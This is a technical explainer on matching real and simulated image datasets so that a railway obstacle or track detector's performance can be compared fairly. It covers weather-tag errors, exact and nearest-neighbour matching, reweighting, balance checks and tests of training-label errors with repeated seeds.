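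Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, can tag photographs without special training. *AnchorReasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small open model, agreed with human annotators about the weather 84% of the time. In *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026), the same model correctly labelled light fog in images from northern Europe in 56% of cases by day but only 9% at night. Some of the disagreement may come from differing definitions of fog. Even so, average accuracy over all weather is a poor guide to whether a model can recognise fog. *Multi-label Scene Classification for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a similar weakness on uncommon combinations of attributes, which a model has seldom seen in training.

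*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 232 ODD concepts, with ten images of each. The best results came from giving the model definitions, asking it to reason step by step, and splitting the task into parts such as weather and signs. But most of the images show daytime scenes, and because each has only one correct label, the test does not measure how often a model reports fog that isn't there. Larger or newer models may well do better than these four, but a team still has to measure the accuracy of its chosen tagger on its own images.

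### Tagging along predefined dimensions

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, developed a way to tag images automatically and check the tags. They first cut every pedestrian out of the street and railway images and discarded the smallest cut-outs. For each dimension, such as age, they then used CLIP, a model that scores how well text fits an image, to select the description that best fitted each cut-out, such as "young" or "adult".

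To measure the quality of the tags, the researchers checked 60 examples of each by hand in each dataset. They estimated precision, the share of people with a tag who deserve it, and recall, the share of people who deserve a tag who receive it. These are some results for two of the datasets:

| Tag | Precision, road (BDD100k) | Recall, road | Precision, rail (RailSem19) | Recall, rail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
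| Adult | 95% | 76% | 97% | 55% |
| Young | 69% | 93% | 42% | 94% |
| Female | 84% | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Bright clothing | 81% | 30% | 79% | 66% |
| Construction worker | not tested | not tested | 65% | 55% |

In a check of 60 examples, only 42% of the people whom CLIP tagged as young in the railway images were young. The 95% interval runs from about 30% to 54%, so a check of this size can expose a poor tag but can't measure its quality precisely. The researchers discarded small pedestrians partly because neither CLIP nor a person could tag them reliably. They also argued that distant people matter less for braking, but this argument is weaker for trains, which need a long distance to stop.

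Wrong tags mix the groups together and usually make them look more alike than they are. The researchers therefore derived a correction. If m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates on images with and without a tag, p is the precision of the tag, and q is the share of untagged images that are rightly untagged, the corrected miss rate for the tagged attribute is:

m = [q m₁ − (1 − p) m₂] / (p + q − 1)

Gannamaneni and colleagues tried the method on a model meant to recognise people in 202,599 photographs of celebrities with human-made tags. The model failed on 68% of women wearing hats. The estimate from CLIP's tags was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. For people wearing hats and without beards, the true figure was 51%, but the correction raised the estimate from 33% to 69%. They consider it safer to overestimate a weakness than to underestimate it. That is reasonable when searching for weaknesses,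 but in a comparison an error in either direction can lead to the wrong decision.

### How wrong fog tags leave an imbalance behind

Suppose again that simulation makes no difference to the obstacle detector, which misses 5% of obstacles in clear weather and 20% in fog. The simulator log records the weather exactly. An automatic tagger labels the real images but recognises only half of the foggy ones. It tags 100 images as foggy and 900 as clear, although 100 of those 900 are foggy. To match the tagged mix, the team selects 360 clear and 40 foggy images from the simulated dataset.

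| | Fog according to the records | True fog | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Selected simulated images | 10% | 10% | 6.5% |

The records show a perfect match, but a false gap of 1.5 points remains. Reporting clear weather separately doesn't solve the problem, because the detector appears to miss 6.7% of obstacles in "clear" real images and 5% in clear simulated ones. A tagger as poor as the one in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* would widen the false gap to 2 points if the real fog were all light and evenly split between day and night, because it would recognise about a third of that fog.

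Using the same tagger on both datasets makes the comparison less accurate here, although it seems fairer. If the tagger also recognises half of the simulated fog, 43% of the simulated images tagged as clear are foggy, compared with 11% of the real ones, because the simulated dataset had more fog to miss. After matching on these tags, about 49% of the selected simulated images would be foggy, and the false gap would be more than 4 points. The team should use the exact log where it has one and focus on improving the photographs' tags.

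The correction formula works in this example if the tagger overlooks foggy images at random. With m₁ at 6.67%, m₂ at 20%, p at 800/900 and q at 1, it gives the true 5% for clear weather. But a tagger is more likely to overlook thin fog, in which the detector performs better. If the detector misses 28% of obstacles in the fog that the tagger recognises and 12% in the fog that it overlooks, the formula gives 3% instead of 5%. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the tagger's and detector's errors were sometimes related. A more dependable remedy is to have people check the images tagged as clear, starting with those from times and places where fog is likely.

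### Too many combinations

Each attribute multiplies the number of combinations to be matched across the datasets. Six attributes with four values each give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, so a dataset of 1,000 images leaves at least 3,096 of them empty. A seventh four-valued attribute raises the number to 16,384. Matching algorithms can ease this problem, but it is still a good reason to leave out attributes that hardly matter.

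Software testers have long used combinatorial test design to handle large numbers of combinations. They choose tests so that every pair of values from different attributes occurs together at least once, rather than trying every full combination. Six attributes with four values each have 240 such pairs. One test covers 15 of them, so at least 16 tests are needed, and in practice a few more.

In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues applied this to a scene in which a child crosses the road in front of a car. Ten attributes gave 11,520 combinations, and ruling out wet or icy roads without reflections left 9,216. A program covered all 321 possible pairs of values with 21 tests, and all possible combinations of three values with 73. Sets of 21 randomly chosen tests missed about 28 pairs on average, and even 100 random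 tests sometimes missed one or two.

Covering all pairs does not match two datasets, however. Take three attributes with two values each, and two datasets with equal numbers of images of each scene listed:

| Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|
| Clear, day, person | Clear, day, tree |
| Clear, night, tree | Clear, night, person |
| Fog, day, tree | Fog, day, person |
| Fog, night, person | Fog, night, tree |

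Both datasets contain every pair of values in the same proportions, but they have no scene in common. If a detector misses half of the people in fog at night and 10% of obstacles in every other scene, its miss rate is 20% on dataset A and 10% on dataset B, because only dataset A contains the combination of person, fog and night.

Gladisch and colleagues say they are interested in individual tests, not aggregate results. Wiesbrock objects that combinatorial test sets ignore how often each condition occurs. When comparing datasets, these test sets are most useful for planning. A team can generate one list of scenes that covers all pairs, then collect the same number of real and simulated images of each scene. The two datasets will match on the listed attributes because they share the list, even if it leaves out some pairs.

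## Making the two datasets alike

A team that has not yet collected its images can plan both datasets from one list of scenes. Otherwise, it must select or weight the images it has until the datasets match. Either way, it can follow Stuart's four steps: define what counts as similar, match the datasets, check the match and redo it if necessary, and only then compare performance.

Recording the same scenes twice is the strongest method because, unlike the other methods, it also matches attributes that the team hasn't written down, such as the colour of a station wall.

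### Recording the same scene in both conditions

Pairing by design means recording the same scene on separate visits, once in each condition, and comparing the detector's results pair by pair. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) recorded such pairs on Swiss roads, driving each route once in fog, rain, snow or darkness and once by day in clear weather. A program then used the GPS positions from the two drives to match each image taken in bad conditions with a clear one from roughly the same spot. The dataset has 4,006 such pairs, about 1,000 for each bad condition.

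The clear images also improved the labels. Annotators first marked what they could recognise in the foggy image, then used its clear counterpart to fill in what the fog hid. This took an average of 3.3 hours per image, or about 13,000 hours in total.

Two images of the same place can still show different traffic. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) trained a detector on ACDC images from all conditions. Its average precision was 53.0 in fog but 32.3 in clear weather. Fog is unlikely to make objects easier to detect, so they compared the objects in the images. Those in the clear images were smaller on average and more often of kinds that are hard to detect, which they think explains some of the gap. They scored each condition as a whole rather than pair by pair, so differences between routes may also have contributed. A team that pairs images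 by place should still match on objects that can move. For a train, the team could put the same test obstacle at the same point on the line in both runs.

The datasets can also differ in how the camera was mounted. Sakaridis and colleagues put it behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow, but in front of it at night and in clear weather. Because every foggy image was taken through glass and no clear-weather image was, later matching cannot separate the effect of the fog from that of the glass.

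Matching on a grid of routes and conditions is less demanding than pairing individual images. The dataset in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) has four routes, each recorded in fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light, and one extra scenario in good light. If a team uses the same number of images from each combination of route and condition, the route can't be a confounder. However, weather and lighting are alternatives in this grid, so it doesn't include fog at night.

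Test halls give the most control over real weather. In *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, Fadl, Schön and colleagues (2025) placed a ball, a car and a pedestrian dummy at ten distances from 5 to 50 metres. They recorded these objects in dry air, in five intensities of rain from 20 to 100 mm per hour, and in fog that thinned over about ten minutes as visibility rose from 8 to 100 metres. The detector YOLO11x found the dummy at every distance in dry air but missed it at 40 metres in the heaviest rain. Since the dummy and its distance were the same, the rain is the obvious cause.

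The drawback is less variety. The hall yielded 29,404 foggy images, but they come from only ten runs with the same three motionless objects. In dry air and rain, successive frames were so similar that Fadl and colleagues used only 20 per sequence in their evaluation. The fog also drifted, so they needed at least 30 seconds of images to match an average visibility reading. There was no wind or dust, and 50 metres is far less than a train needs to stop. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024), which used the same facility, states that it puts reproducible weather ahead of natural-looking weather. That priority is sensible for comparing conditions, but it weakens any claim about performance outdoors.

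Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, used a fog machine in a car park instead. They tested lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and recorded every scene without fog before switching on the machine. The fog was patchy, so they could not tell from the machine's setting how much fog lay in front of a car. They therefore measured the strength of the car's reflection with and without fog, and graded each sequence by the ratio of the two. A ratio of at least 0.70 counted as easy and one below 0.40 as hard. It would also help in camera tests to record how much fog there was between the lens and the obstacle, as well as whether the machine was on.

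Simulators can produce exact pairs cheaply. *FogDrive* provides every frame without fog and in three fog densities, calculating each foggy pixel from the clear one:

I = J t + A (1 − t), with t = exp(−β d)

J is the pixel's colour in clear air, A is the light scattered by the fog, d is the distance to the object, and β is larger in denser fog. In the densest setting, an object keeps 5% of its contrast at 50 metres and about 22% at 25 metres.

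Shapiro and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to log the movements of every car and pedestrian in clear weather, then replayed the log in fog, rain and darkness. But the clear and foggy scenes also differed in wetness, which ranged from 0 to 10 on the simulator's scale in clear weather and from 60 to 100 in fog, so a comparison of the two would include the effect of wet surfaces. To pair real with simulated images, a team needs a simulated replica of each real scene, and pairs of any kind require statistical tests designed for them.

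### Sorting images into cells

If the images already exist, the most transparent method is to sort them by scene and discard the surplus:

1. Divide each attribute into classes, such as clear and fog, or distances of under 100 metres, 100 to 300 metres and over 300 metres.
2. Put each image into the cell for its combination of classes.
3. Set aside any cell that only one dataset fills.
4. Choose a target mix, then discard images at random from the remaining cells until both datasets have it.

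Suppose the team wants the simulated images to have the real mix of 80% clear weather and 20% fog. If n_S(k) is the number of simulated images in cell k and p_R(k) is that cell's share of the real dataset, the largest matched set has this many images:

N = the smallest value of n_S(k) / p_R(k)

For the obstacle detector, the 400 clear images allow a matched dataset of at most 400 / 0.8 = 500 images, and the 600 foggy images allow at most 600 / 0.2 = 3,000. The smaller limit is 500, so the team keeps all 400 clear images and 100 of the foggy ones.

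This removes both false results that the full datasets gave. If simulation makes no difference, the detector should miss about 20 obstacles in clear weather and 20 in fog, which is 8% of 500, the same as the real miss rate. If the simulated images are too easy, it should miss about 8 + 12 = 20 obstacles, or 4%, and the difference from the real 8% is now visible.

Matching the datasets this way discards half the simulated images, including 500 of the 600 foggy ones. A team that cares mainly about fog could instead give both datasets a 50/50 mix of clear and foggy images. It would then keep 200 clear and 200 foggy real images, and 400 clear and 400 foggy simulated ones. For the simulator whose images are too easy, the expected gap would rise from 4 points to 5.5, because foggy images count for more.

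Statisticians call the method exact matching when the classes are the attribute's own values, and coarsened exact matching when they are wider bands of values. *Caliper Synthetic Matching* (2024) describes the coarsened version as having the transparency of exact matching and balancing attributes jointly, so that the datasets agree on combinations of attributes as well as on the totals for each one. The method suits a handful of attributes with a few classes each, because with more attributes or classes, many combinations soon have no data. Stuart cites a 1947 study that started with groups of 671 and 523 people and found only 23 pairs that agreed on six attributes.

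Wider bands fill more cells but allow larger differences inside them, as when light and dense fog share one class.

### Nearest-neighbour matching

Nearest-neighbour matching uses measurements such as distance and visibility directly, without grouping them into bands. The team rescales the attributes to make them comparable and defines a distance between images. For each image in one dataset, it finds the closest image in the other. It drops pairs that are farther apart than a limit, called a caliper, and averages the differences in performance across the remaining pairs.

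The team must also decide whether an image can appear in more than one pair. Reuse gives closer pairs, but the result then depends heavily on a few images that appear in many pairs. Searching all possible pairs takes very little computation for two sets of 1,000 images, although *Centroid-Referenced Mahalanobis Matching (CRM)* (2026) points out that it takes a lot for very large collections.

Matched pairs are rarely identical, and the leftover differences matter more as the number of attributes grows. In *When Does Inexact Matching Ensure Balance and Inference without Adjustment?*, Jin (2026) shows when these differences are small enough to ignore. The proof covers matching on continuous attributes, where one group has plenty of candidates for every member of the other and each candidate is used at most once. With up to three attributes, the leftover differences become negligible compared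 with chance error as the datasets grow. With four they can be as large as chance error, and with more than four they can be larger.

In Jin's examples of failure, the imbalance shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/d) and chance error in proportion to n^(−1/2), where n is the number of images and d is the number of attributes. Ignoring constants, 1,000 images give a chance error of about 0.03 and an imbalance of about 0.03 for four attributes or 0.06 for five. These figures illustrate rates and are not predictions for a particular dataset, but they are a good reason to match on few continuous attributes and correct for the remaining imbalance.

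### Testing two weak pedestrian figures

Gannamaneni and colleagues used nearest-neighbour matching in their 2023 study of simulated pedestrians. A network that labels every pixel of a street scene had done worse on some of the simulator's 3D pedestrian figures than on others. Those figures might have been harder to recognise in themselves, or they might have appeared more often in difficult positions, such as far away or behind a car.

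The researchers generated 7,394 images of one simulated town and trained the network on them. They recorded an IoU for each pedestrian and excluded those with an IoU of 0, those more than 100 metres away, and those with bounding boxes larger than 100,000 pixels, which left 24,424 pedestrians.

They matched on five attributes: distance from the vehicle, visible share of the body, number of pixels, area of the bounding box, and horizontal position in the image. They rescaled each attribute to run from 0 to 1 and used ordinary straight-line distance:

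dist(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₅ − y₅)²]

For example, two pedestrians who differ by 0.05 in distance, 0.10 in visibility, 0.01 in pixels and 0.12 in position, and have boxes of equal area, are √0.027 ≈ 0.16 apart. The algorithm then compares two figures as follows:

1. Start with the figure that has fewer pedestrians.
2. For each of them, find the most similar pedestrian of the other figure.
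3. Keep the pair only if the distance is at most 0.2.
4. Subtract the weaker figure's IoU from the stronger figure's in each pair, and average the differences.

Before using the method, the researchers checked whether similar pedestrians had similar scores. The IoU differences between randomly paired pedestrians had a standard deviation of about 0.35. Matching on one attribute reduced this by up to 13%, and adding more attributes reduced it further, but by less each time. The researchers then compared the two weakest pedestrian figures, numbers 9 and 23, with the four strongest. The table gives the weak figures' IoU deficits.

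| Compared with | Figure 9, unmatched | Figure 9, matched | Figure 23, unmatched | Figure 23, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 26 (strongest) | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |
| Figure 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| Figure 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| Figure 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |

Matching almost eliminated figure 9's deficit but increased figure 23's. Gannamaneni and colleagues concluded that figure 9 had mostly appeared in difficult positions, while figure 23 was probably a real weakness of the network. More training images of figure 9 would therefore be wasted effort, but more of figure 23 might help, since it had only about half as many examples as figure 26.

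The pedestrians left over from the matching support the explanation for figure 9. Even figure 26, the strongest figure, did badly in the positions where figure 9 usually appeared. Its pedestrians that resembled figure 9's had an average IoU of 0.38, compared with 0.62 for the others.

Excluding complete misses is the study's most serious limitation for safety purposes. If the network missed 30% of one figure's pedestrians and 10% of another's, but outlined the rest equally well, this method would show no difference. The researchers excluded the misses to focus on pedestrians the network had recognised, but the missed pedestrians matter most in a safety case.

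If one figure is smaller than another, matching on pixel count and box area may also have removed part of the effect being tested. Matching children with adults on height removes part of the effect in the same way.

The limit of 0.2 is loose, since it allows a pair to differ by almost 20 metres in distance if they agree on everything else. Box area is a bigger problem. If the largest box was close to the 100,000-pixel limit, boxes of 200 and 2,000 pixels were only about 0.02 apart, although the pedestrian in the smaller box would be much harder to outline. A logarithmic scale would have separated them better. Jin's results also suggest that, with five continuous attributes, the differences left after matching may matter. None of the five attributes describes weather or lighting.

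The results table doesn't include confidence intervals or the number of pairs. If the IoU differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.3, a 95% interval would be about ±0.06 with 100 pairs and ±0.02 with 1,000, and wider if the algorithm reused many pedestrians. Figure 23's deficits of 0.22 or more would be clear in either case. Figure 9's true differences could be zero or a few hundredths in either direction. Figure 8 had fewer pedestrians than figure 9, so the algorithm started from figure 8's positions instead, and that comparison measures something slightly different from the others in the column.

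Finally, the scores appear to come from the images the network trained on. The study shows well how matching can change a conclusion, but a safety case would need the same analysis on separate test images, with the misses included.

Later work looked for weaknesses that nobody suspected. In 2025, Gannamaneni and colleagues combined their automatic image tags with SliceLine, an algorithm that searches combinations of attributes for the groups on which a component performs worst. Weiß, Drabek and colleagues, in *safe.trAIn*, the final report on Fraunhofer's part of that project, call the method Semantic Performance Discrepancy. They used it on railway images to identify a pedestrian detector's five weakest groups, limiting the search to combinations of four attributes because errors in the tags accumulate. The search doesn't match each group with the rest of the data on other attributes, so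 the team still needs a matched comparison to learn why a group is weak.

### Reweighting

Reweighting keeps all the images but makes some count for more than others. To give the simulated dataset the real mix, the team divides each cell's real share by its simulated share:

w(k) = p_R(k) / p_S(k)

Each clear simulated image gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, and each foggy one gets 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3. For the simulator that makes things too easy, the 8 misses in clear weather count as 16 and the 72 in fog count as 24. Dividing the total of 40 by the total weight of 1,000 gives a miss rate of 4%, as before.

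Unequal weights make a result less precise than the number of images suggests. The effective sample size is the number of independent, equally weighted images that would give the same precision. A common approximation is:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The sums run over all the images. Here Σ w = 400 × 2 + 600 × 1/3 = 1,000, and Σ w² = 400 × 4 + 600 × 1/9 ≈ 1,667, so n_eff = 1,000² / 1,667 = 600. The weighted set is about as informative as 600 unweighted images, while cutting leaves 500.

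The approximation understates the benefit of reweighting here because it assumes that results vary equally in every kind of scene. Misses are more common in fog, so the fog result needs more images, and reweighting keeps 600 foggy images while cutting keeps 100. If the miss rate is 12% in fog and 2% elsewhere, the standard error, or typical chance error, is about 0.86 percentage points after cutting and 0.62 after reweighting.

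Reweighting works well when both datasets contain a reasonable number of every kind of scene, but badly when one has very few images of a kind that needs a large weight. If the simulated dataset had 990 clear images and only 10 foggy ones, for example, each foggy image would need a weight of 20. The effective sample size would fall to about 215, and one extra miss in fog would raise the overall miss rate by 2 percentage points.

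If there are too many attributes to count the images in each cell, the team can estimate the weights with a statistical model. The propensity score is the probability that an image belongs to a particular dataset, given its attributes. In the example, 400 of the 1,200 clear images are simulated, so a clear image has a propensity score of 1/3, and a foggy one has 600 / 800 = 3/4. Weighting each simulated image by (1 − score) / score again gives 2 for clear images and 1/3 for foggy ones. With many attributes, the scores are only as accurate as the model used to estimate them. Entropy balancing, which *Centroid-Referenced Mahalanobis Matching (CRM)* lists among the established methods, instead searches directly for weights that make chosen averages agree. It guarantees that those averages match, but combinations of attributes that the team leaves out may still differ.

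### Regression adjustment

Regression adjustment leaves the datasets as they are and corrects the results. The team fits a formula that predicts the chance of a miss from a scene's attributes and the dataset it came from. They then use the formula to predict each dataset's miss rate for the same mix of scenes, and compare the two rates. This suits small differences that remain after matching, and attributes with too many values to divide into cells.

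The method depends on the formula having the right shape. Suppose simulation makes no difference, and the detector misses 1% of obstacles at 100 metres, 4% at 200, 9% at 300 and 16% at 400. Half of the real obstacles are at 100 metres and half at 200, while the simulated ones are split evenly between 300 and 400. A straight line through the real results predicts 7% at 300 metres and 10% at 400, for an average of 8.5%. The detector misses 12.5% of the simulated obstacles, so the team would wrongly attribute the gap of 4 percentage points to the simulator, when it is entirely due to distance.

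Stuart warns that regression can even increase the error when the groups differ greatly and the true relationship is moderately curved. If the groups have no distances in common, matching fails immediately, but the usual checks on a regression don't reveal the problem. Stuart therefore recommends using the methods together. For the obstacle detector, that would mean matching first, so that regression only has to correct small differences between similar scenes.

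### Checking the balance

After matching or weighting, the team should check that the datasets really are alike. The usual measure for a single attribute is the standardised difference, which divides the difference between the averages by the typical spread. For the share of foggy images it is:

d = (p_S − p_R) / √{[p_S(1 − p_S) + p_R(1 − p_R)] / 2}

With fog in 60% of the simulated images and 20% of the real ones, d = 0.4 / √0.2 ≈ 0.89. Cutting reduces d to zero, and so does reweighting if the team uses the weights when it calculates the simulated share.

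Researchers often accept a standardised difference below 0.1, but a safety case needs a limit based on its tolerance. Fog shares of 24% and 20% give a standardised difference of just under 0.1. The detector's miss rate is 15 percentage points higher in fog than in clear weather, so the extra 4 percentage points of fog create a false gap of 0.04 × 15 = 0.6 points between the datasets. That is harmless if the tolerance is 5 points but not if it is 1. A significance test is a poor substitute for this calculation, because a team could pass it by discarding images until the test was too weak to detect the imbalance.

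Standardised differences for single attributes can miss an imbalance in their combinations. Suppose the 500 simulated images left after cutting have the same shares of fog and of people as the real ones:

| Scene | Real images | Simulated images | Miss rate in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, person | 40% | 48% | 5% |
| Clear, tree | 40% | 32% | 5% |
| Fog, person | 10% | 2% | 30% |
| Fog, tree | 10% | 18% | 10% |

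In both datasets, 20% of images have fog and 50% have people, so the standardised difference is zero for each attribute. However, the overall miss rate is 8% on the real images and 6.4% on the simulated ones, because people in fog are the hardest to detect and the simulated dataset has fewer of them. This mismatch is visible in a joint table like this one, or when "person in fog" is treated as a separate attribute, which has an absolute standardised difference of 0.34.

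With many attributes, a full joint table is mostly empty, so the team can instead make tables for every pair of attributes and for any larger combination that is likely to be difficult. If a table shows an imbalance, the team can narrow the bands, add the combination to the matching or change the caliper, then check again. Stuart says researchers may repeat the matching and keep the best-balanced version, as long as they don't use the outcomes (here, the detector's scores) to choose it.

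### Scenes that only one dataset contains

No method can match a kind of scene that one of the datasets lacks. Stuart gives the example of a study of teenagers in which all the heavy drug users are also heavy drinkers, so researchers cannot separate the effects of the drugs from those of alcohol. Similarly, if all of a railway team's simulated images showed night and all its real ones showed day, the team could not separate the effect of simulation from that of lighting.

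Partial gaps are more common. Suppose 50 of the 200 foggy real images show fog denser than any in the simulated dataset, and the detector misses 20 of the 50 obstacles in them. It is best to simulate dense fog, or to photograph the missing scenes if the gap is in the real data. If that isn't possible, the team can discard the 50 images and match the rest. The miss rate on the real images then falls from 8% (80 of 1,000) to 6.3% (60 of 950), although the detector hasn't improved.

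Discarding scenes changes what the comparison measures. For the simulator that makes things too easy, the gap was 4 points in the real mix of weather and 6 in the simulated mix. Without the dense fog, the result applies only to the scenes that both datasets contain, not to either original mix. A caliper has the same effect, because it removes images that have no close neighbour. The team should therefore report how many scenes of each kind it discarded and limit its claim to those that remain.

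The team can also calculate how much the missing scenes could matter. Dense fog makes up 5% of the real images, and the detector's miss rate in simulated dense fog could be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall simulated miss rate for the real mix is therefore uncertain by up to 5 points, however many other images the team tests. If the tolerance is also 5 points, the team can't claim that the simulator is good enough for the whole ODD. The team can still make that claim for clear weather and lighter fog, and use only real images for dense fog.

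## Comparing accurate with inaccurate labels

Label accuracy is one of the easiest attributes to test on matched data because a team can give the same image two sets of labels, one accurate and one inaccurate. To compare fog with clear weather, the team has to record or simulate the same scene twice.

Errors in training labels may cause the component to learn the wrong behaviour, while errors in test labels make its score wrong without changing the component. A team can measure the effect of training errors by training the component once with accurate labels and once with inaccurate ones, then testing both versions against the same accurate labels. To measure the effect of test errors, it trains the component once and scores the same outputs against both the accurate and the inaccurate test labels.

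### The label sensitivity test

Schnitzer and colleagues propose a sensitivity test for errors in the training labels:

1. Take a set of training images with accurate labels, D_acc.
2. Copy it and alter some of the labels to make D_inacc.
3. Train the same model on each set, which gives two versions, F_acc and F_inacc.
4. Test both on D_test, a separate set of images with accurate labels.
5. Check that the difference in performance is within the tolerance:

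|PI(F_acc, D_test) − PI(F_inacc, D_test)| ≤ ε

PI is the performance indicator, which is the mean IoU for the track detector. D_acc and D_inacc contain the same images, so they match on weather, obstacles, distance and even unrecorded attributes.

The test labels have to be accurate because a component can score well by repeating a mistake in them. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of one annotator who marks only the metal rails and another who marks the whole track. Suppose the whole track is correct and covers 10,000 pixels, and the rails cover 2,000 of them. A detector that has learned to outline the rails perfectly has an IoU of 0.2 against the correct label, but an IoU of 1 against a test label that also marks only the rails.

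Comparing a carefully labelled collection of images with a different, carelessly labelled one would be cheaper, but it reintroduces confounders. Suppose the careful collection mostly shows clear weather, and a detector trained on it misses 5% of obstacles in clear weather and 20% in fog. The careless collection contains more fog. With accurate labels, a detector trained on it would miss 5% in clear weather and 10% in fog, but the label errors raise these figures to 7% and 12%. On test images that are 80% clear and 20% foggy, both detectors miss 8%. The careless labels therefore seem harmless, although they raised the second detector's miss rate from 6% to 8%.

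Even within one collection, the images with poor labels are seldom a random selection. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, found that most of the unlabelled objects in four well-known datasets were small, partly hidden or crowded together. In a laboratory experiment with aerial and satellite images, Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024), in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, found that annotators did worse where objects were scarce. Obstacles on a railway line are similarly scarce. *Smooth bounding box for object detection* (2026) attributes errors in box position to tired annotators rather than to the image, but the errors would still vary with the scene if a tired annotator labelled all the night images.

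### Choosing realistic errors

The test is informative only if the altered labels resemble the mistakes annotators make. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), which draws on practitioners' experience, traces inaccurate boxes to ambiguous rules about partly hidden objects, loose quality checks, fatigue and unstable software.

In *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection*, Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues (2025) altered training labels in three ways. They trained a small detector on 598 images from KITTI (German street scenes) and on 698 from BDD100K (American street scenes). The table gives the detector's mean average precision (average precision averaged over the kinds of object) for three training runs.

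| Change to the training labels | KITTI | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 14.4 |
| Remove 20% of boxes | 41.9 | 12.7 |
| Remove 50% of boxes | 29.4 | 9.5 |
| Add one false box per image | 41.6 | 14.2 |
| Add five false boxes per image | 33.3 | 13.0 |
| Shift and resize boxes slightly in 20% of images | 39.4 | 11.8 |
| Shift and resize boxes more in 20% of images | 35.0 | 11.3 |

They conclude that missing boxes do the most damage. This is true of the stronger changes, but among the weaker ones, shifted boxes did more damage. The ranking means little in any case, because nobody can say how many missing boxes are equivalent to one shifted box.

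These errors were random, and Schnitzer and colleagues cite research showing that neural networks can tolerate them well. The results on KITTI suggest that a team with a few hundred images may not be able to rely on this. Systematic errors are more worrying, because the component can learn them as if they were part of the task. In *3D Annotation Of Arbitrary Objects In The Wild* (2021), semi-automatic labels for scooters left out small details and had an IoU of 0.81 with careful manual labels. The model trained on the semi-automatic labels reached an IoU of only 0.63. *VSRD++* (2025) tested a method that works out three-dimensional boxes from objects' outlines. Shrinking every outline so that the objects covered 1% less of the image area lowered the average precision on easy cases from 77.6 to 64.0, and a 5% loss lowered it to 32.0.

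Some systematic label errors depend on how the object is moving. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, examined boxes that annotators had fitted to lidar measurements. A lidar may take 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, during which a car at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres. Annotators had placed boxes where the laser hit the object, rather than where the object was at the label's timestamp. The boxes were up to 2.5 metres out, mostly along the direction of travel, and the error grew with speed.

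For the obstacle detector, a team should remove labels more often from small, distant and foggy obstacles than from near ones. For the track detector, it should move all borders in the same direction, or apply the rails-only rule to the share of images that one annotator would label. If the team has reviewed and corrected its training labels, a better option is to train one version on the labels from before the review and another on the labels from after it, because both versions then use the same images and the errors are real.

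### Separating label effects from chance

Training the same model twice on the same labels usually gives slightly different scores, because the initial parameter values and the order of the images are random. A number called the seed determines both. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language models, treats repeated runs with new seeds as the control condition, since they show how much scores vary when only the seed changes.

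How much scores vary between random seeds depends heavily on the dataset. For four detectors trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, *Order Matters* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.15 points of average precision over three seeds. In *LUMA* (2026), the standard deviation of mean IoU was 0.11 points on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and 0.49 on the more varied ADE20K. With those standard deviations, two runs with the same settings would differ by more than 0.3 points on Cityscapes, or 1.4 on ADE20K, about 5% of the time. The variation can be far larger on small datasets. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), the standard deviation averaged 28% of the score, and one detector scored 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2 with three seeds.

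A team should therefore train several pairs of models, using the same seed for both members of a pair and a new seed for each pair. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) used four shared seeds in this way to calculate differences within each seed. If the label errors are random, the team should also draw a new set of errors for each pair, or the result will depend on which labels it happened to alter.

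Suppose five pairs of track detectors give IoU losses of 1.2, 2.0, 1.5, 2.4 and 0.9 points. The mean is 1.6 and the standard deviation, s, is 0.60. The 95% confidence interval for n pairs is:

mean ± t × s / √n

For five pairs, t is 2.78, so the interval is 1.6 ± 0.75, or about 0.9 to 2.4 points. If ε is 2 points, the average loss is within the tolerance, but the true loss may exceed it. With three pairs and the same spread, t would be 4.30 and the margin would be 1.5 points.

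Failing to find a difference does not show that performance is equal. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared two versions of an image classifier over three seeds and found an average difference of 0.1 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 0.8. It concludes that establishing equal performance would take an equivalence test. The interval also covers only random variation in training, so it doesn't show how much the result would change with different test images.

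### From the test models to the component in use

The sensitivity test measures the effect of label errors on F_acc and F_inacc, but the component deployed in the train may be neither of these. Schnitzer and colleagues say that the result transfers to that component only if its training setup is the same, including the architecture and the initial parameter values.

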